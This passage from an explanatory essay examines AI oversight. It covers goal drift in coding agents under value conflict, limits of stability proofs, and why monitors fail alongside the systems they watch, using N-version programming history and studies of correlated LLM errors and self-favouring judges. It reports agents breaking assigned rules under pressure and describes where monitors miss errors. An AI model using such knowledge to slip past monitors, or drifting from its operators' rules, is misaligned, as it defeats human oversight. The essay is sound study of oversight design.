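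*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tests each value conflict in both directions. In one test, GPT-5 mini had a rule that favoured speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth of 12 tasks, it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, the model seldom broke the rule. A long context or a general susceptibility to persuasion should have caused drift in both directions, so the difference suggests that training had given the model a preference for security. Grok Code Fast 1 did not fit this pattern and drifted away from privacy under pressure.

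By the usual measure, GPT-5 mini's goal drifted, but its values may have been stable and may have caused it to disobey. The emergency department scenario in Menon and colleagues' study shows the problem even more clearly. The assigned goal was to treat insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so an agent that ignored dying patients because they had no insurance would get a perfect drift score of zero.

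A better test of values would use choices unrelated to the task. Researchers could give a model 200 varied dilemmas in a fresh conversation and again after a long task, leaving out the assigned goal both times. If the model's answers changed consistently across many dilemmas, a misread instruction would be a less likely explanation.

### What a proof of stability would need

Engineers can prove that an aircraft stays within a safe set of states because they can measure its state, the limits are fixed, and equations predict its motion. Proving that an AI system's values are stable would likewise require a way to measure those values, fixed limits on them, and equations that predict how they change.

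Dongre and colleagues' model of drift shows what such a proof might look like. Its state variable, D, is the divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They suggest that D tends to return to a resting level. If its distance from that level halves each turn and random disturbances then add at most 1, a distance of 8 falls to at most 5 after one turn and 3.5 after two, and the upper limit keeps falling towards 2.

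This is a real stability result, but only if the halving and the limit on disturbances hold on every turn. The evidence comes from conversations of about ten turns, and Dongre and colleagues call their bound an aid to interpretation, not a universal proof. As printed, it also fails in a case it is meant to explain. The bound is

|D(t) − D\*| ≤ λᵗ|D(0) − D\*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ),

where D\* is the resting level, λ a number between 0 and 1, ε the largest disturbance and δ the average strength of the reminders. When reminders are stronger than disturbances, the last term is negative, so the right-hand side eventually falls below zero, which no distance can do.

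Activation capping provably keeps the projection at or above τ at the capped stages, whatever the user writes, because the correction sets it to the larger of h·v and τ. This guarantees only a position on an axis, and roughly 40% of the harmful answers remained while the guarantee held.

Training makes it harder to keep a fixed reference for measuring drift. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from the first 0.22% of a model's initial training could still steer the finished model. However, the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of that training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A developer who keeps an old vector may be measuring something slightly different after retraining. But if the developer recomputes the vector from the retrained model, it may have shifted along with the behaviour it is supposed to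 check.

### A standard that learns

The same difficulty arises if the normative layer itself learns. Suppose, generously, that researchers could represent a system's values at time t as a point V(t) and the standard it must meet as another point S(t). The distance between the system's current values and the original standard, S(0), obeys

|V(t) − S(0)| ≤ |V(t) − S(t)| + |S(t) − S(0)|.

The monitor controls only the first term on the right. If it keeps the values within 0.1 of the current standard, but learning moves the standard by 0.02 a week in one direction, then after a year the standard will have moved 1.04 and the values about as far, without the monitor ever raising an alarm.

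A proof of stability must therefore limit the second term too. This requires a measurable state, a fixed reference and a rule of change for the normative layer, so the original problem recurs one level up. Adding another layer to supervise the learning would repeat the problem, as in the regress objection, unless something at the top stays fixed.

The fixed part could be a limit on how far the standard may move from where it started. With a limit of 0.3, the values stay within 0.4 of the original standard. The fixed part could also be a procedure, such as requiring two people to approve every revision. This controls who can change the standard but not how far it moves over many revisions.

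A limit on how far a system's values can move from their original standard blocks improvements as well as damage. An emergency department that began by treating insured patients first should move far from that standard. Measuring the distance can't distinguish a correction from a corruption, so somebody would still have to judge the new standard on its merits.

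## When the monitor makes the same mistakes as the system it watches

A monitor that applies the right standards can still miss an error if whatever misled the base layer also misleads the monitor. An invoice agent may believe a forged letter announcing a new bank account, and a monitor that reads the same letter may believe it too. The rate at which errors get through is

P(undetected error) = P(base layer wrong) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the base layer is wrong).

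The second factor is the monitor's miss rate, the share of the base layer's errors that it fails to catch. Suppose the base layer gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and the monitor misjudges 100 of the same 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the monitor misses 10 of the base layer's errors, and 1% of tasks fail undetected. If the monitor instead misses 60 of those errors, 6% of tasks fail undetected. The monitor is right 90% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't show which case applies.

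### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Early calculations of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently, which made the chance of two failing together the product of their failure rates.

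Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is usually wrong even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

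Independence accounts for only the first term. The second term measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. An example with two equally common classes of input shows this.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Both programs fail | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |

If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 1% of inputs instead of 1.81%. When the first program fails, the input is almost certainly a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 10% to about 18%. The effect is larger when the difficulty is concentrated in fewer inputs. If one input in six is hard enough that 60% of programs fail on it, and no program fails on the rest, the average failure rate is still 10%, but both programs fail on 6% of inputs.

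The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence, since very reliable programs may fail only on a few inputs that nearly all of them get wrong.

### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever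 any of a version's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested reference program.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

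Some pairs were much worse than that total suggests. One Irvine version failed on only 0.09% of inputs, but those included all 323 inputs on which one Virginia version failed. An engineer who chose the Irvine version as a monitor for its low failure rate could have missed all of the Virginia version's errors.

Sometimes the programmers made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

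### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found few identical faults.

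In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also done their own testing, and that the students' programs were more reliable than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. The critics had not tested independence statistically, but a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities did, and it also rejected independence.

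A criticism that matters more for monitoring came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who pointed out that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its versions make *similar* errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any joint failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority, and so no answer, has also failed. That is true of a flight control system that must keep working, but if stopping is safe, a disagreement between two wrong answers is a useful alarm. Knight and Leveson's paper describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

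When three versions voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. This was a large improvement, but smaller than engineers would have expected if they had assumed that the versions failed independently.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed all 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

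Using a different agent helped surprisingly little. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

Majority voting in groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Some groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared the same fault.

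### Agreement on wrong answers

Language models often learn from similar text, so researchers have asked whether they also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

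| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 33% | 13% |

Some of this excess probably reflects the questions, since a well-written wrong option attracts anyone who half knows the subject. But on Hugging Face, two models also agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for company.

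The 60% figure is not a monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and approves the base layer's answer if the two match. Then

miss rate = P(monitor also wrong, given base layer wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong).

Kim and colleagues measured the second factor. If the monitor gets half of the base layer's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the failures. With a base error rate of 10%, 3% of tasks then fail undetected, not the 6% you would get by treating the agreement rate as the miss rate. A monitor that reads the base layer's reasoning may do better, because it can catch an error in a problem it couldn't solve, or worse, because it may accept a fluent but wrong argument.

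### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to measuring what a monitor misses. They first needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't rise just because two models were both accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. For example, if two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they are both right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 64% of the time, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) =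 0.25. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than chance would predict.

The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

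In one case, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. If the models did no better without the options, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a miss rate of at least 51%. The same calculation gives at least 33% for Llama. These are rough lower limits for one judge, but they show that a capable model can be a poor monitor when it relies on its own knowledge.

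Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Undetected errors may still become less common. For example, if better models cut the base error rate from 10% to 5% while the monitor's miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, undetected errors fall from 4% to 3%. But a designer who expected the miss rate to fall as well would overestimate the improvement. The study is correlational and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

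Some newer evidence looks more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, published in June 2026, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against written criteria. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding.

The significance of an overlap in errors depends on how often the models were wrong. Suppose overlap is the number of items both models misjudge divided by the number that at least one misjudges. If each model misjudges 10% of items, a 20% overlap means that they share a third of their errors, over three times as many as they would if their errors were independent. If each misjudges a third of items, independent errors would produce the same 20% overlap. The figure also combines two kinds of error, rejecting good work and passing bad work, and only the second lets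 failures through. A strict model that makes the first kind and a lenient model that makes the second will have little overlap.

### A different model

The easiest remedy is to use a monitor from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that this often helps more than self-checking or using a monitor from the same family. Whether the monitor also needs to be stronger seems to depend on the task. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one on a multiple-choice knowledge test. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger monitor did better, presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

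*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written and which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Both approaches used the same number of reviews, so the gain didn't come from an extra attempt.

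The mixed pair's advantage may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its difference from Claude, because the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The errors were also planted, so they may not be the ones Claude tends to make, which are the ones a different model should help most with. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

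The theory helps explain why changing the supplier may not be enough. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different development methods. Joint failures then depend on whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. In the example with two classes of input, suppose the monitor fails on 19% of the inputs that are easy for the base layer and on 1% of those that are hard for it. Both then fail on only 0.19% of inputs, less often than if their failures were independent. Small differences between methods are unlikely to achieve this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures.

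### Different information, exact checks and real results

Giving a monitor different information can make a hard input easy to check. Several models may all believe the forged letter, but a clerk who phones the supplier on the old number will discover the fraud. The record of replaced values described earlier helped in the same way, without a better model. But different information has to add something. When Song's reviewers worked without the original conversation or the requirements, the results barely changed.

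Exact checkers, where they exist, have the best evidence behind them. SOFAI-LM's checker, for example, shared no mistakes with the models whose colourings it tested. The weak point of an exact checker is the requirement it enforces. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles. If the people who write the base program and the checker misread such a passage in the same way, the checker will approve the error every time. It is therefore safer for them to work from separately written requirements, or at least for someone to compare their interpretations.

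A test against the world avoids even that problem, because the result doesn't depend on how anybody reads the requirements. The bank ledger shows whether a payment arrived, even if the agent and its monitor both report that it did. But this test may come too late to stop the payment, and tests run in advance cover only the cases somebody tries. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's versions passed their 200 tests, but 21 later failed. A fault that appears once in 1,000 inputs has only about an 18% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

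Whichever remedy a designer chooses, they should measure the monitor's miss rate on real errors. Experts could check a random sample of the invoice agent's payments, including those the monitor approved, and count how many of the wrong ones it had passed. With 100 wrong payments in the sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. This isn't practical for systems that hardly ever fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

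### Why the third and fourth layers add less

If one monitor misses too many errors, a designer may want to add more monitors. Suppose the base layer makes 100 errors, 60 ordinary and 40 stubborn, and every monitor of a certain kind misses 10% of the ordinary errors it checks and 90% of the stubborn ones. Each new monitor checks only the errors the earlier ones missed.

| | Ordinary errors left | Stubborn errors left | Total left | Newly caught |
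|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base layer alone | 60 | 40 | 100 | |
| Second layer | 6 | 36 | 42 | 58 |
| Third layer | 0.6 | 32.4 | 33 | 9 |
| Fourth layer | 0.1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 3.8 |

The third layer is no worse a monitor than the second, but the errors that reach it are harder to catch, because the second has already caught most of those that this kind of monitor can catch. A designer who assumed independence would multiply the number of remaining errors by 42% at each layer and expect only about 7 to remain after the fourth, a quarter of the real number. The number of new false alarms falls less sharply than the number of caught errors. If each monitor flags 5% of the 900 correct actions, and half of the third layer's false alarms repeat the second layer's, the third layer adds about 22 false alarms while catching 9 more errors.

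Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern for majority votes. They had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a plausible distribution in which a single program fails on about one input in 5,000. Five programs voting reduced failures by a factor of about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs. If the programs had failed independently, five would have been enough to get below that rate, and would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 100,000. Adding voters can even raise the failure rate, because it makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose after that.

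A mixed panel should do better than identical monitors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel that decides whether to approve changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. It combines different model families with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and some roles have a veto. In tests on the paper's own scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the panel also had more members and stricter rules. The tests also left out ambiguous cases, where validators would be most likely to err together.

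In the example with 100 errors, a fairly poor monitor whose failures were unrelated to the second layer's would be a better third layer than another monitor of the original kind. If it missed half of all errors, both ordinary and stubborn, it would cut the remaining 42 to 21. Adding two more monitors of the original kind would leave 29.
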